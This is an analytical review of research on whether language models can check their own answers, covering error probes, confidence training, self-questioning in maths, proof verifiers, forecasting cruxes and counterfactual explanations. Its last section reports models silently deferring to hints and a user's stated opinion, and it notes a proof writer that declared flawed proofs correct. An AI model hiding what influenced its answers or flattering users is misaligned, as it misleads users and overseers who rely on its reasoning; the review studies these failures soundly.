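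The main gap in the evidence is that Ghasemabadi and Niu don't compare Gnosis with semantic entropy or any other method that samples repeatedly. They cite the computation repeated sampling requires as a reason for building Gnosis, but don't show how much accuracy a developer would gain or lose by switching to Gnosis. They also don't report results for consistent errors separately. Tan and colleagues found that simpler probes were about ten points worse on those errors, so Gnosis may well be worse on them too.

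It is also unclear how much of what Gnosis detects is specific to one model. When Ghasemabadi and Niu trained Gnosis on Qwen3 1.7B and applied it to the 4B Thinking model, it scored 93% on mathematics, against 96% for a version trained on the larger model. Developers could therefore reuse Gnosis within a model family without retraining it, though it worked less well between models with different styles of answering. The result also suggests that Gnosis partly detects general signs of a hard question or a confused answer, since a network trained on one model's knowledge would otherwise be a poor guide to another's.

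### What a model learns when trained to predict its own accuracy

A probe can predict errors either because it detects the model's uncertainty or because it has learned which kinds of question the model gets wrong. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) tried to distinguish these explanations by training ten small open-weight models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. The models made each prediction before answering, without writing out any reasoning.

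Multiple-choice questions let them calculate two quantities exactly. Accuracy is the probability that the model gives to the right option. Consistency measures how concentrated its probabilities are on any single option, right or wrong:

*consistency = 1 − H / ln M*

where *H* is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the options and *M* is the number of options. Three invented cases with four options show the difference:

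| The model's probabilities | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 97% on the right option, 1% on each of the others | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 25% on every option | 0.25 | 0 |
| 97% on one wrong option, 1% on each of the others | 0.01 | 0.88 |

In the last case, a consistent error, confidence would be low if it tracked accuracy, but as high as for the right answer if it tracked consistency.

Yax and colleagues fine-tuned each model together with a simple probe on its final layer to predict the model's measured accuracy on each question. They tested on whole topics left out of training, such as ophthalmology and philosophy. Before training, they asked the models to state their chance of being right as a percentage. These percentages had a correlation of 0.04 with actual accuracy, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. After training, the probe's predictions had a correlation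 of 0.73. Some of the gain may come from reading a probe instead of asking for a number, but there was a gain for every model and every set of questions.

The improvement came from different sources on different questions. For Qwen3.5-9B on the medical topics left out of training, trained confidence correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. It greatly overestimated accuracy on many questions where the model reliably chose a wrong option. It also never fell below 25%, the level of guessing, although the model's accuracy was lower than that on many questions.

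In arithmetic, by contrast, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The test questions were easy multiplication, closely related to the training questions, which included harder multiplication and easy addition and subtraction. But when Yax and colleagues asked the models trained on arithmetic about science or medicine, their confidence followed consistency again. Across all 38,581 test questions, the further a question was from the training material, the closer confidence came to consistency.

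Yax and colleagues compare these two signals to first-person and third-person knowledge. A model can estimate how settled its answer is on any question without having seen similar ones. But it needs graded examples of its performance on a topic to learn that it is bad at that topic, as an outside observer would. The order of learning supports this account. Confidence began to track consistency early in training. It began to track accuracy on individual training questions later, and for science and medicine this did not extend to new topics.

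They also ruled out the possibility that the probe behind the first signal was merely reading answer probabilities off the model's final layer, which directly determines them. When they moved the probe to the middle of the network, confidence still followed consistency but lost most of its relationship with accuracy.

The experiment covers only small models that answer multiple-choice questions without reasoning. Writing out the reasoning or checking a finished draft might expose a contradiction that a model can't detect beforehand. Still, one would expect this result if true and false beliefs can look the same in a model's internal states. It also fits the finding that Tan and colleagues' probes performed worse on consistent errors.

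### Asking a model whether it is confabulating

Without training, these small models gave almost useless answers to "How likely are you to be right?" Larger models can do better, but their answers may not mainly measure how likely they are to be right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested models that could either commit to an answer or abstain, and found that their stated confidence predicted whether they would commit better than it predicted whether they were right.

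Training can turn this into a useful report of uncertainty. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* finds that after fine-tuning, the internal states behind a model's confidence report contain more information about how uncertain its direct answer is. If Yax and colleagues' result holds more widely, a trained model asked about an unfamiliar topic can report that its answer is unsettled, for example by admitting that it is guessing a stranger's birthday. But a model that firmly holds a false belief will say that it is not confabulating. That reply would be correct under Farquhar and colleagues' narrow definition, although the answer would still be false.

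Other training results look more encouraging. MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”* describes RLCR, a method that rewards a model for accurate confidence as well as right answers. It cut calibration error by up to 90%, including on tasks outside its training. But better calibration doesn't by itself show which answers are wrong. *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models* (2025) provides stronger evidence, because training also widened the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers on unfamiliar medical and legal questions. This is still compatible with Yax and colleagues' findings. Right answers are usually more consistent than wrong ones, so confidence based on consistency will be higher for right answers on average, but it will also be high for wrong answers that the model gives consistently.

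On those errors, the model lacks information about how often it has been wrong on similar questions, which a developer can supply directly. The system in *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) retrieves records of similar past tasks, each with the model's stated confidence, the outcome and a lesson. The model reads them, names any recurring failure and restates its confidence. The system averages this figure with a statistical estimate from the same records. Such records could show a model that it often gets a certain kind of legal question wrong, even when all its samples agree. But someone has to grade the past answers first, and the records would apply to the kind of question without showing which particular new answer is false.

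## Asking "What if this step is wrong?" in mathematical reasoning

Self-questioning should work better on a worked solution to a mathematics problem than on a date or a name, because a checker can redo each step of the solution. In *Counterfactual Self-Questioning for Stable Policy Optimization in Language Models*, Parab (2025) has a model check its own solution with the question "What if this step is wrong?" and then trains the model on the results.

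### Recomputing a step and recalling a fact

If a draft gives 17 × 24 as 398, a model can check it by splitting the product into 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, which add up to 408. This check requires only the numbers in the problem and the rules of multiplication. A model can't check a stranger's birthday this way, because no calculation leads to the right date.

Some problems are also much easier to check than to solve. Filling in a Sudoku grid can take a long search, but checking it only requires looking at each row, column and box. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) used 37 models to estimate, for nine kinds of task, how much accuracy a system would gain by sampling answers until a checker accepted one. For example, if a model is right 60% of the time and 75% of the answers its checker accepts are right, the gain is 15 percentage points. Gains were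 larger for school mathematics, competition mathematics, Sudoku and a logic puzzle than for questions that depend on knowledge of science or everyday life. Matrix multiplication wasn't among the tasks with the largest gains, since checking a product is no easier than working it out again.

When models checked their own answers, though, the gains were small on every task. Newer models may gain little partly because they already check as they go. Lu and colleagues searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of those from DeepSeek's reasoning models, but in only 1 to 2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

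The contrast with facts is also only partial. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to recognise the right cure before they could name it. At that stage, a model could reject a false answer that it couldn't correct, which is enough for it to abstain. Models trained on too little text could do neither. After retraining on a changed fact, the models gave the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct.

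### How Counterfactual Self-Questioning works

Parab's training procedure has four steps:

1. The model solves a problem step by step.
2. A prompt shows the model this solution and tells it to find the earliest step likely to be wrong, ask "What if this step is wrong?" and describe how the reasoning would change.
3. The model solves the problem again on that supposition. Each such attempt counts as one "critic", and there are between one and three.
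4. Training makes the better solutions in the group more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The prompt in the second step describes the solution as another model's work, which may reduce the model's bias toward its own answer, as it did in Kumaran and colleagues' tests. But the prompt is also worded as if there were an error, even when the solution is right. Parab acknowledges that critics sometimes assume errors that don't exist, particularly in small models.

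The training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several solutions to the same problem. Each solution receives a reward:

*R = 1.0 × correct + 0.7 × repair − 0.2 × instability*

The first term is 1 if the final answer matches the answer key. Repair is 1 if the original solution was wrong and this one is right. Instability covers faults such as a missing final answer or a change to the problem. The training then compares each reward with the group's average:

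*advantage = R − average R of the group*

A positive advantage makes a solution more likely in future. Suppose the problem is 17 × 24, the model first answers 398, one critic answers 408 and another never reaches an answer:

| Solution | Correct | Repair | Instability | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 398 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Critic 1: 408 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.7 | +1.2 |
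| Critic 2: no answer | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.2 | −0.7 |

The average reward is 0.5, so training favours the first critic's solution. Training also penalises a critic for abandoning a right answer. If the original and one critic are right and the other critic switches to a wrong answer, the rewards are 1, 1 and 0, and the last solution has an advantage of −0.67. When every solution is wrong in the same way, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

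The update formula raises the probability of a good solution given the problem alone, without the questions that led to it, so the model could learn to produce the repaired solution on the first attempt. But the reward doesn't depend on whether the question identified the real mistake. A critic that ignored the draft and solved the problem from scratch would also earn a reward of 1.7.

Parab calls the method "verifier-free", and the summary on the paper's listing page attributes the improvement to "internally generated supervision alone". No second model judges the solutions, but the correctness and repair terms both require the known answer, so that answer, rather than the model's own criticism, determines which solution was right.

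### Claimed gains and measured gains

The full paper claims gains of 6.7 to 12.4 percentage points over ordinary step-by-step prompting, and 3.1 to 5.8 points over other verification methods. The claimed gains cover three sets of problems: GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH (high-school and competition problems) and Minerva-style quantitative questions. The listing page's summary omits the figures. Every results table in the paper, including those in the appendix, covers only GSM8K, and none includes another verification method.

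| Model | Critics | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B | 2 | 8.36% | 10.84% | 2.48 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | 33.03% | 35.28% | 2.25 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 | 33.14% | 35.84% | 2.70 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3 | 32.55% | 33.43% | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1 | 59.72% | 59.89% | 0.18 |
| Mathstral-7B | 2 | – | – | 0.18 |

The largest gain is 2.70 points, but the appendix gives 2.53 for the same configuration. The claimed minimum of 6.7 may be a relative figure, because 2.25 points is 6.8% of 33.03, but nothing in the tables corresponds to 12.4. Parab reports no accuracy for Mathstral, a model specialised in mathematics. Mathstral's gain is identical to Llama-3.2-3B's in both points and relative terms, so that row may be a copying error.

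A gain of 0.18 points means solving fewer than two more problems per thousand. The untrained Llama-3.2-1B's score varied by more than that between configurations. The evidence is better for Qwen2-0.5B, which improved by 1.6 to 3.0 points in all three training runs.

Adding a third critic reduced the gain for Llama-3.2-1B. Parab reports that disagreement between critics rose from 41% with two to 68% with three, and that many of the extra criticisms were contradictory or unproductive. A single critic found the first wrong step in 58% of cases, while at least one critic found it in 74% of cases with two critics and 69% with three. If two critics each succeeded 58% of the time independently, at least one would succeed 82% of the time, so they apparently tend to miss the same errors. These detection rates cover only solutions that contain an error, so they don't show how often a critic reports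 an error in a correct solution.

It is also unclear whether the questioning caused the gains. To find out, Parab would need to compare it with the same training without the questions. The paper describes its baseline once as plain prompting with no reinforcement learning and once as the same training pipeline without critiques, but the columns labelled "base" and "trained" suggest that it was the untrained model. Elsewhere, GRPO without self-questioning has produced much larger gains:

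- *Qwen2.5-0.5B, a newer model of the same size as Parab's smallest:* from 21% to 37.5% on GSM8K when only right answers earned a reward, according to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025).
- *Llama-3.1-8B:* from 70% to 82% on GSM8K, according to *Rethinking Local Learning* (2026).
- *Llama-3.2-3B, the model that gained 0.18 points in Parab's test:* from 29% to 43% on a different set of problems, according to *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026).

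This comparison shows that rewarding right answers could easily account for all of Parab's gains. Because the training settings differ, we can't conclude from it that the questions did harm.

Parab suggests that small models gain most because they do little checking of their own. But they may also be poor critics. *Mind the Gap* (2024) measured how much models improved on GSM8K when they used their own checks to filter their answers. The smallest Qwen-1.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, gained nothing or got slightly worse with every type of check, while the 7-billion-parameter version improved with all of them.

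The low starting scores suggest that part of the gain could also come from learning to finish sooner. In Wu and Yao (2025), *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch*, the same Llama models scored 50% and 74% on GSM8K with plain step-by-step prompting, well above Parab's results even after training. Parab cut off every solution at 256 tokens, whereas the solutions in Wu and Yao's test averaged 366, so the limit may have stopped many solutions before their final answer.

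Parab also proposes using the critics to check a draft at answer time. If any critic produces a corrected solution that passes consistency checks, the system releases the most common answer among those that passed. Otherwise, it keeps the draft. Parab writes that this "improves robustness" and that most of the gains remain without this check, but gives no figures for either claim. The paper therefore tests the question as a way to train a model and gives no repair or damage rates for using it as a check before release.

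### Checking a guess before solving

Wu and Yao reverse the usual order by giving the model an answer to check before it has written anything. For mathematics problems, this answer is always 1. They present it as a guess that may be wrong, ask the model to check it and then solve the problem, and start the model's reply with "If the answer 1 is correct,".

Even a bad guess can help, because checking it makes the model write out the problem's conditions. In one example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The tempting answer for the ball is 10 cents. To check a guess of $1 for the ball, the model has to work out that the bat would cost $2 and the total would be $3. Both conditions are then in its input, which makes it more likely to reach the right answer of 5 cents.

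The figures below are averages of the published results for the six models tested on each set. GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and MATH500 is a selection of problems from MATH.

| Questions | Step by step | Checking a guess first | Extra text written |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 73% | 81% | 46% |
| MATH500 | 49% | 55% | 37% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 37% | 40% | 22% |

The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond fits the contrast between recomputing an answer and recalling it, since checking a random option doesn't supply missing knowledge. Wu and Yao also report 94.9% on that set with Gemini 3 Pro Preview, about 30% fewer errors than without the guess. The set has only 198 questions, so the difference is about four answers.

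For tasks such as programming, where no trivial guess makes sense, Wu and Yao have the model write a draft and then check it in a second call. This is a real check on a draft answer. The second prompt contains the code but not the reasoning behind it. They compare it with ordinary self-correction, which shows the model both. Because they report how often the first or second answer was right, it is possible to work out repair and damage rates, assuming that the first drafts were as accurate as in their single-answer test. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of programming problems:

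| Problems and what the checker sees | Right at first | Repair rate | Damage rate | Right after check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code only | 81% | 65% | 4% | 90% |
| HumanEval, code and reasoning | 81% | 42% | 4% | 86% |
| MBPP, code only | 57% | 29% | 14% | 62% |
| MBPP, code and reasoning | 57% | 13% | 11% | 56% |

Leaving out the old reasoning raised the repair rate on both sets. More impressively, the checked answer on HumanEval was right 90% of the time, while at least one of two separately written solutions was right 85% of the time. Checking therefore did better than a perfect choice between two fresh attempts. On MBPP it did about a point worse than a perfect choice, which is still good because a real system can't choose perfectly. These rates are far better than most of those Pawitan and Holmes found when they asked models to think again.

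Wu and Yao present a theorem that checking a guess first never makes a right answer less likely. It assumes that checking is easier for the model than solving, and that the model will respect any condition it has written down. The second assumption fails in their own examples. In a problem about renovating a house, the model rejected the guess of 1 but then took "increased the value by 150%" to mean that the house was worth 150% of its price, when it was worth 250%. The model had solved this problem correctly with ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Wu and Yao describe such cases as non-negligible, especially in small models, but don't report a damage rate for the single-call version. As a safeguard, they suggest accepting an answer only when both methods agree. The methods could still agree on a wrong answer if the model misreads the problem the same way both times, because recomputing a step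 doesn't correct a misreading.

### Training a model to assess its own proofs

An answer key is of little use for judging proofs, because many proofs have no final number to compare and bad reasoning can still lead to a right number. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a separate verifier to read a proof, list its flaws and score it. A rigorous proof scores 1, a sound one with minor gaps scores 0.5, and a fatally flawed one scores 0. Mathematicians supplied the initial scores that the verifier was trained to match.

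A verifier rewarded for matching those scores could correctly give a bad proof 0, describe a flaw that wasn't there, and still receive the full reward. So Shao and colleagues trained a meta-verifier to judge whether the listed flaws were real and justified the score. Adding its judgement to the reward raised the average quality of the verifier's reports from 0.85 to 0.96 without changing the accuracy of the scores. The meta-verifier also measured that quality, so the increase isn't independent evidence that the reports improved.

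Before they trained the proof writer to assess itself, it tended to declare its own proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws. Their remedy was to have the model write a proof followed by an assessment of it, and to reward both:

*R = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × assessment score*

The proof score comes from the verifier. The assessment score is high when the model's own score is close to the verifier's and the flaws the model describes are real. A sound proof with an accurate assessment gets a reward of 1. A worthless proof gets 0.24 if the model identifies its flaws, and 0 if the model claims it is sound. By contrast, Parab's reward gives no credit for admitting an error the model has not fixed.

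The finished model can use its own assessment to decide whether to keep working. On problems shortlisted for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, its proofs improved substantially as it revised them up to seven times. The proofs it rated highest also scored well above its average, so its assessments distinguished better proofs from worse ones. Repeated runs of the system's own verifier graded the proofs in this test.

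Human experts graded DeepSeekMath-V2's contest results. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. On problems it didn't fully solve, it usually identified the real flaws in its proofs. At this stage, one model both wrote and checked the proofs, so this is good evidence that a model can learn to audit its own mathematical reasoning. The model learned this from a verifier whose training began with expert judgements.

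The contest method also took a great deal of computation. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times, for a total of 4,096 checks before the first revision. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, or until one passed all 64 checks. Repetition can expose subtle errors. If each check had an independent 5% chance of catching a flaw, all 64 would miss it about 4% of the time. But checks by the same model aren't fully independent, and a flaw it consistently misses would pass every one.

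## Asking what evidence would change the conclusion

A forecast or a medical recommendation is harder to check than a mathematical proof, which a checker can judge from its written steps. Forecasts and recommendations rest on facts about the world, and the answer may leave out the most important ones. Asking the model what evidence would change its conclusion can bring them out. If the reply is specific, a developer can look up that evidence before releasing the draft.

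However, the request could be about the world (what would show the answer to be false) or about the model (what would make it answer differently). Suppose a draft says that the Berlin Wall fell in 1988. A newspaper from November 1989 would show that the draft is wrong. But the model might change its answer just because a user insists on 1991, much as Gemma changed its answers in response to unreliable advice in Kumaran and colleagues' latitude trials.

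A model could be right about itself and wrong about the world, or vice versa. A developer can test the model's claims about itself without knowing the correct answer, by changing the input and asking again, but needs outside evidence to test its claims about the world.

### Naming the events that would move a forecast

*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can name the evidence that would matter to a forecast. It defines a crux as a smaller question whose answer would change what people believe about a larger one. If the larger question is whether the US will have a recession, a model might generate the smaller question of whether investment in AI data centres will stall within six months. The question of whether the economy will show signs of weakness would be too vague to settle.

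The benchmark uses 293 yes/no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events and the price of a bet serves as an estimate of the event's probability. For each question, a model read up to ten news articles and named one crux that it expected to be settled within a particular 30-day window. Another model then searched the news to find out when that happened. The score measures how far the market moved at that moment:

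*score = p′ log₂(p′/p) + (1 − p′) log₂((1 − p′)/(1 − p))*

Here *p* is the average price over the 24 hours before the crux was settled, and *p′* is the average over the 24 hours after. The score is in bits. A market that doesn't move scores 0, and a move from 50% to 60% scores 0.029.

Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the eight models, averaging 0.016 bits. The baseline of 0.007 bits is the average score over every hour in the window, so it represents a randomly chosen time rather than a randomly chosen crux. The best hour in each window, chosen with hindsight, averaged 0.129 bits. A market that starts at 50% would have to move to about 57% to score 0.016 bits, 55% to score 0.007, and 71% to score 0.129.

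Only two other models, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4, beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin, and Dai and colleagues didn't correct for having tested eight models. Even these results may overstate the models' skill, because markets move mainly when there is news, so a crux about almost any newsworthy event would probably beat a random hour.

When three other models were given the outcomes of Claude Opus 4.6's cruxes, the average squared error of their forecasts fell from 0.198 to 0.176.

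Small differences in wording had a large effect on the score. One question was whether any of the jewels stolen from the Louvre would be returned by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6's crux was whether the police would identify or arrest a suspect, while DeepSeek-V3.1's was whether they would arrest and charge one. The market moved when the police arrested two men, and Claude's crux scored 0.135 bits. Prosecutors filed charges four days later, when traders had already absorbed most of the news, and DeepSeek's crux scored 0.002 bits. For a check on a draft, which has to rely on evidence that already exists, this suggests that the model has to identify the exact fact that would change the conclusion as well as the right topic.

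### Where a model's own samples disagree

In CruxBench, a crux is something in the world. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the word for a sub-question in the model's own reasoning on which its samples disagree, and whose answer may have changed the conclusion. For example, the researchers had a model forecast many times whether Frontier Airlines would file for bankruptcy before May 2026. How much a rival airline's bankruptcy matters is a crux if the forecasts differ over it, but Frontier's cash position is not a crux if every forecast makes the same assumption about it.

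They compared three ways to find cruxes:

- **Asking in advance:** a model predicts the cruxes before seeing any forecast.
- **Reading one sample:** a model reads a single forecast and lists the premises that it depends on.
- **Comparing many samples:** a model reads the forecasts two at a time and lists the factual questions on which they differ.

The comparison takes much more work, because nine forecasts make 36 pairs. Reber and colleagues tested whether one of the less demanding methods would find the same cruxes, using games from the 2026 US college basketball tournament and questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site.

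| | Basketball | Metaculus |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 59 games | 15 events |
| Forecasts per question | 9 | 30 (29 for one event) |
| Why forecasts could differ | Each drew on one of three scouting reports per team | Each ran its own web searches |
| Model that wrote the forecasts | GPT-5.4 nano | GPT-5 nano |
| Model that named cruxes in advance | GPT-5.4 nano | GPT-5.4 |
| What that model could read | All the scouting reports | Only the question |

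To compare two lists of cruxes, they took at most 25 from each, pooled them, and used a small model to group those about the same fact. The overlap is the share of groups that contain cruxes from both lists. This figure is hard to interpret alone, because a crux that resembles no other forms a group of one, which can't include both lists. They therefore calculated a baseline by keeping the groups fixed and shuffling the cruxes' list labels. With 25 cruxes from each list, a group of two has a 51% chance of containing both labels after a shuffle, and a group of five has a 95% chance.

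| Compared with cruxes from many samples | Basketball, overlap | Basketball, shuffled | Metaculus, overlap | Metaculus, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruxes named in advance | 13.4% | 39.2% | 39.9% | 70.9% |
| Cruxes from one sample | 18.8% | 25.1% | 48.5% | 44.0% |

In 55 of the 59 games and 13 of the 15 events, cruxes named in advance matched the discovered ones less often than shuffled labels would. This shows that the two lists differ systematically, not that the model did worse than someone guessing at random. The shuffle shows how much overlap to expect if both lists came from the same source, whereas a list of questions about an unrelated topic would have had no overlap at all.

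The cruxes named in advance and those from the comparison differ partly in how specific they are. For Iowa State against Kentucky, one crux named in advance was whether free throws would decide the game. One from the comparison was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers against Arizona State on 7 March. In the basketball test, 91% of the cruxes from the comparison stated a particular value, compared with 32% of those named in advance. When Reber and colleagues asked the model for specific values, it supplied them, but its cruxes were still mostly about different things from those in the comparison. The overlap stayed at about 17%, and the gap between overlap and baseline narrowed from 24.7 to 16.4 points only because the baseline fell.

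The most relevant result for self-audit comes from comparing how well a model predicts the cruxes of its own forecasts with how well it predicts those of another model's forecasts. A model with special access to its own reasoning should do better on its own forecasts, but the advantage was only about one percentage point.

Reading a single sampled forecast worked better, but in basketball it still missed about 71% of the discovered cruxes. One forecast yields only about 12 cruxes, so it could never have matched all of them, but a random draw of the same size would have missed a smaller share (62%). On Metaculus, one forecast did about as well as a random draw. The cruxes there fell into only about five broad groups per event, so a shortfall would have been hard to detect. Reber and colleagues conclude that high-stakes decisions require many samples, though the evidence for this comes from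 basketball.

Comparing the 36 pairs cost an estimated 6 to 8 cents per game, not counting the forecasts, while asking in advance cost about 1 cent. It is also unclear when to stop adding forecasts, because in basketball the number of distinct cruxes rose from 4 with two forecasts to 28 with nine, with no sign of levelling off.

### Assumptions that every sample shares

The Metaculus comparison was unfair to GPT-5.4, which named cruxes in advance after seeing only the question. The forecasts about Frontier cited a bankruptcy-risk score and the restructuring of Spirit Airlines, both found through web searches. GPT-5.4 could have named these only if it remembered them from training.

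The basketball comparison avoids this problem because the model read every scouting report. But two forecasts based on different reports could differ simply because only one report mentioned those 23 turnovers. Some of the discovered cruxes may therefore reflect how the reports were written rather than what the model was unsure about.

The wording of the request also matters. The basketball prompt that Reber and colleagues print in their main text asks for facts on which "reasonable analysts would take opposing positions", which is closer to a question about the world than about the model's own samples. A Metaculus prompt does ask the model to imagine many copies of itself, but there the forecasts came from a different model. So neither half of the experiment cleanly tests whether a model can predict its own disagreements when asked. The results are better evidence for the practical conclusion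 that a developer can't replace the comparison with a simple request.

It is less certain how much the missed cruxes matter. The overlap counts every crux equally, whether it would reverse the forecast or barely change it. Language models also extracted and matched all the cruxes, and nobody checked the results against human judgement. When Reber and colleagues used a different model to extract cruxes from the same forecasts, the gap shrank by 11 points but did not close.

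The definition creates a more serious limitation for anyone checking a draft. If all 30 forecasts assume that Frontier has plenty of cash, the comparison will never list that assumption, even if it is false and the whole forecast depends on it. Semantic entropy misses consistent errors for the same reason. A model asked in advance can name the assumption, and GPT-5.4 did name Frontier's cash as a possible crux. In Reber and colleagues' test, such a crux counts as a mismatch if the samples agree on it, although it may be what someone should look up.

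The two methods are therefore more useful together than their low overlap suggests. Comparing samples shows where the model's answers vary. Asking in advance what evidence would change the conclusion may reveal an assumption that the model makes every time, although nobody has yet measured how often this happens.

### Editing the question so that the answer changes

A more direct test of self-knowledge is to have the model write an input that would change its answer, then give it that input. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, tried this with seven open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered a question, rewrote the question so that its answer would change to a specified one, and then answered the rewritten version.

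In one example, a Llama model solved a word problem about a care package. The box holds 2 pounds of jelly beans, brownies triple the weight, another 2 pounds of jelly beans go in, and gummy worms double the total. The model correctly answered 16. Told to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25, it changed the first 2 pounds to 3. That makes the correct answer 22, and when the model solved its own revised problem, it answered 26. (Starting with 3.5 pounds would have given 25.)

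The table shows results for the four larger models. One task was to judge whether a film review was positive or negative, and the other was to solve grade-school word problems from GSM8K.

| Model | Reviews: reached the target | Reviews: text changed | Maths: reached the target | Maths: reached the target with the earlier exchange visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94% | 42% | 13% | 61% |
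| Gemma 2 27B | 99% | 72% | 6% | 85% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 98% | 48% | 0% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 92% | 49% | 3% | 54% |

The high scores on film reviews are less impressive than they look, because the models changed roughly half the text or more, and anyone can make a positive review negative by rewriting most of it. An edit explains a judgement only if it is small. If changing "gripping" to "slow" is enough to reverse the verdict, that word was important, but if the model replaces the whole sentence, the reader learns almost nothing about what the verdict depended on.

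The low scores on maths are also hard to interpret. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues asked for the answer without any working, so a model could write a good revised problem and then get the arithmetic wrong. The jelly-bean example contains both kinds of mistake. To separate them, the experimenters would need to calculate the correct answer to each revised problem, and their published scores don't include this.

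The last column of the table is the most useful for designing a check. Models gave the target answer far more often when the earlier exchange, including the target, was still in the context. Mistral Small went from 0% to 86% on identically worded problems, presumably because it picked up the number from the conversation. This is why Chain-of-Verification hides the draft, and why a test of a model's claim about itself has to start with a clean prompt. If a model's output includes the claim that it would have recommended a different drug for a patient under 60, the developer should give it the case of a 59-year-old in a new conversation. Asking in the same conversation mostly tests whether the model's next answer will be consistent with what it just wrote.

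### Whether an explanation helps someone else predict the model

A model's explanation can be useful even if the model can't write a good counterfactual. An explanation has counterfactual simulatability if it helps someone predict how the model will answer a changed version of the question. For example, if a model answers "no" to "Do all birds fly?" and explains that penguins can't, a reader can infer that it will answer "yes" to "Do some birds fly?"

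*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested whether a model's explanations help others predict its answers to changed questions. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 answered yes/no questions. Two language models acting as judges then predicted how these models would answer changed questions, first without an explanation and then with one. Explanations raised the weaker judge's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the stronger judge's by about 15, and they also helped human participants.

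These gains probably overstate how much the judges learned. Judges could decline to guess, and declining seems to have counted as a wrong answer, because the weaker judge scored only 40.5% without explanations on one kind of changed question, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Part of the improvement may therefore come from judges becoming more willing to guess.

Explanations improved predictions of the model's answers by almost the same amount whether the model wrote them as reasoning before its answer or as justifications afterwards. Hong and Roth found slightly larger gains with the justifications. So an explanation can help people predict a model even if it doesn't record how the model reached its answer, or if the answer is false. If a model explains that it thinks the Berlin Wall fell in 1988, a reader can predict what it will say when asked whether the wall fell in 1989,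 but still has no reason to believe it.

### Training a model to admit what influenced it

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, base a training reward on this kind of prediction and mainly use it to expose the influence of hints. They add a hint to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a particular option, and the model reasons in writing and answers. A second model, the simulator, reads that reasoning and predicts what the first model would have answered without the hint. The first model also answers the question without the hint, so a program can check the prediction.

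If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning up to ten times to state what influenced it. Training then makes the reasoning that led to correct predictions more likely and the misleading reasoning less likely. The reward doesn't depend on whether the answer is right or whether the model should have trusted a professor, so the model can keep following the cue as long as it says so in its reasoning. Training also discourages the model from claiming to have followed a cue that made no difference.

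One test question came from someone who had eaten the last doughnut after her husband said he was saving it. She asked whether this was morally unacceptable and added that she thought the answer was no. Before training, gpt-oss-120b noted her opinion, then answered "no" on the grounds that the offence was minor. After training, it reasoned that people would typically judge the act unacceptable, then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective." It still answered "no", but readers could now see from its reasoning that it was deferring to her opinion.

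On a set of logic questions, the simulator identified 12% of cue-driven answers from the reasoning before training and 87% after, with false alarms below 3%. Training worked much better than telling the model about the test in the prompt. A small version with gpt-oss-20b costs about $6 and takes two and a half hours.

The improvement was much smaller when the changed questions were more varied. Hase and Potts had a model write related questions, for example by replacing "most" with "least" or asking about a gas mixture instead of a mineral mixture. Training raised the simulator's accuracy on these questions by about 2 points. On two of the four sets of questions, even that gain came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict, not from its reasoning becoming more informative. Training produced no gain on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

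Training on one kind of change also didn't help with the other. Training on cues carried over to new cues that favoured an answer, but it helped little with cues against one, such as a note marking an option as incorrect. Qwen3-235B's combined score for catching influenced answers and avoiding false alarms rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favour, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against. Much of the improvement was confined to familiar kinds of question, as it was for the models that Yax and colleagues trained to predict their own accuracy. Hase and Potts's models seem to have learned to report a particular kind of influence, which is a narrower skill than predicting what would change their answers. Their accuracy also fell, usually by 1 or 2 points.

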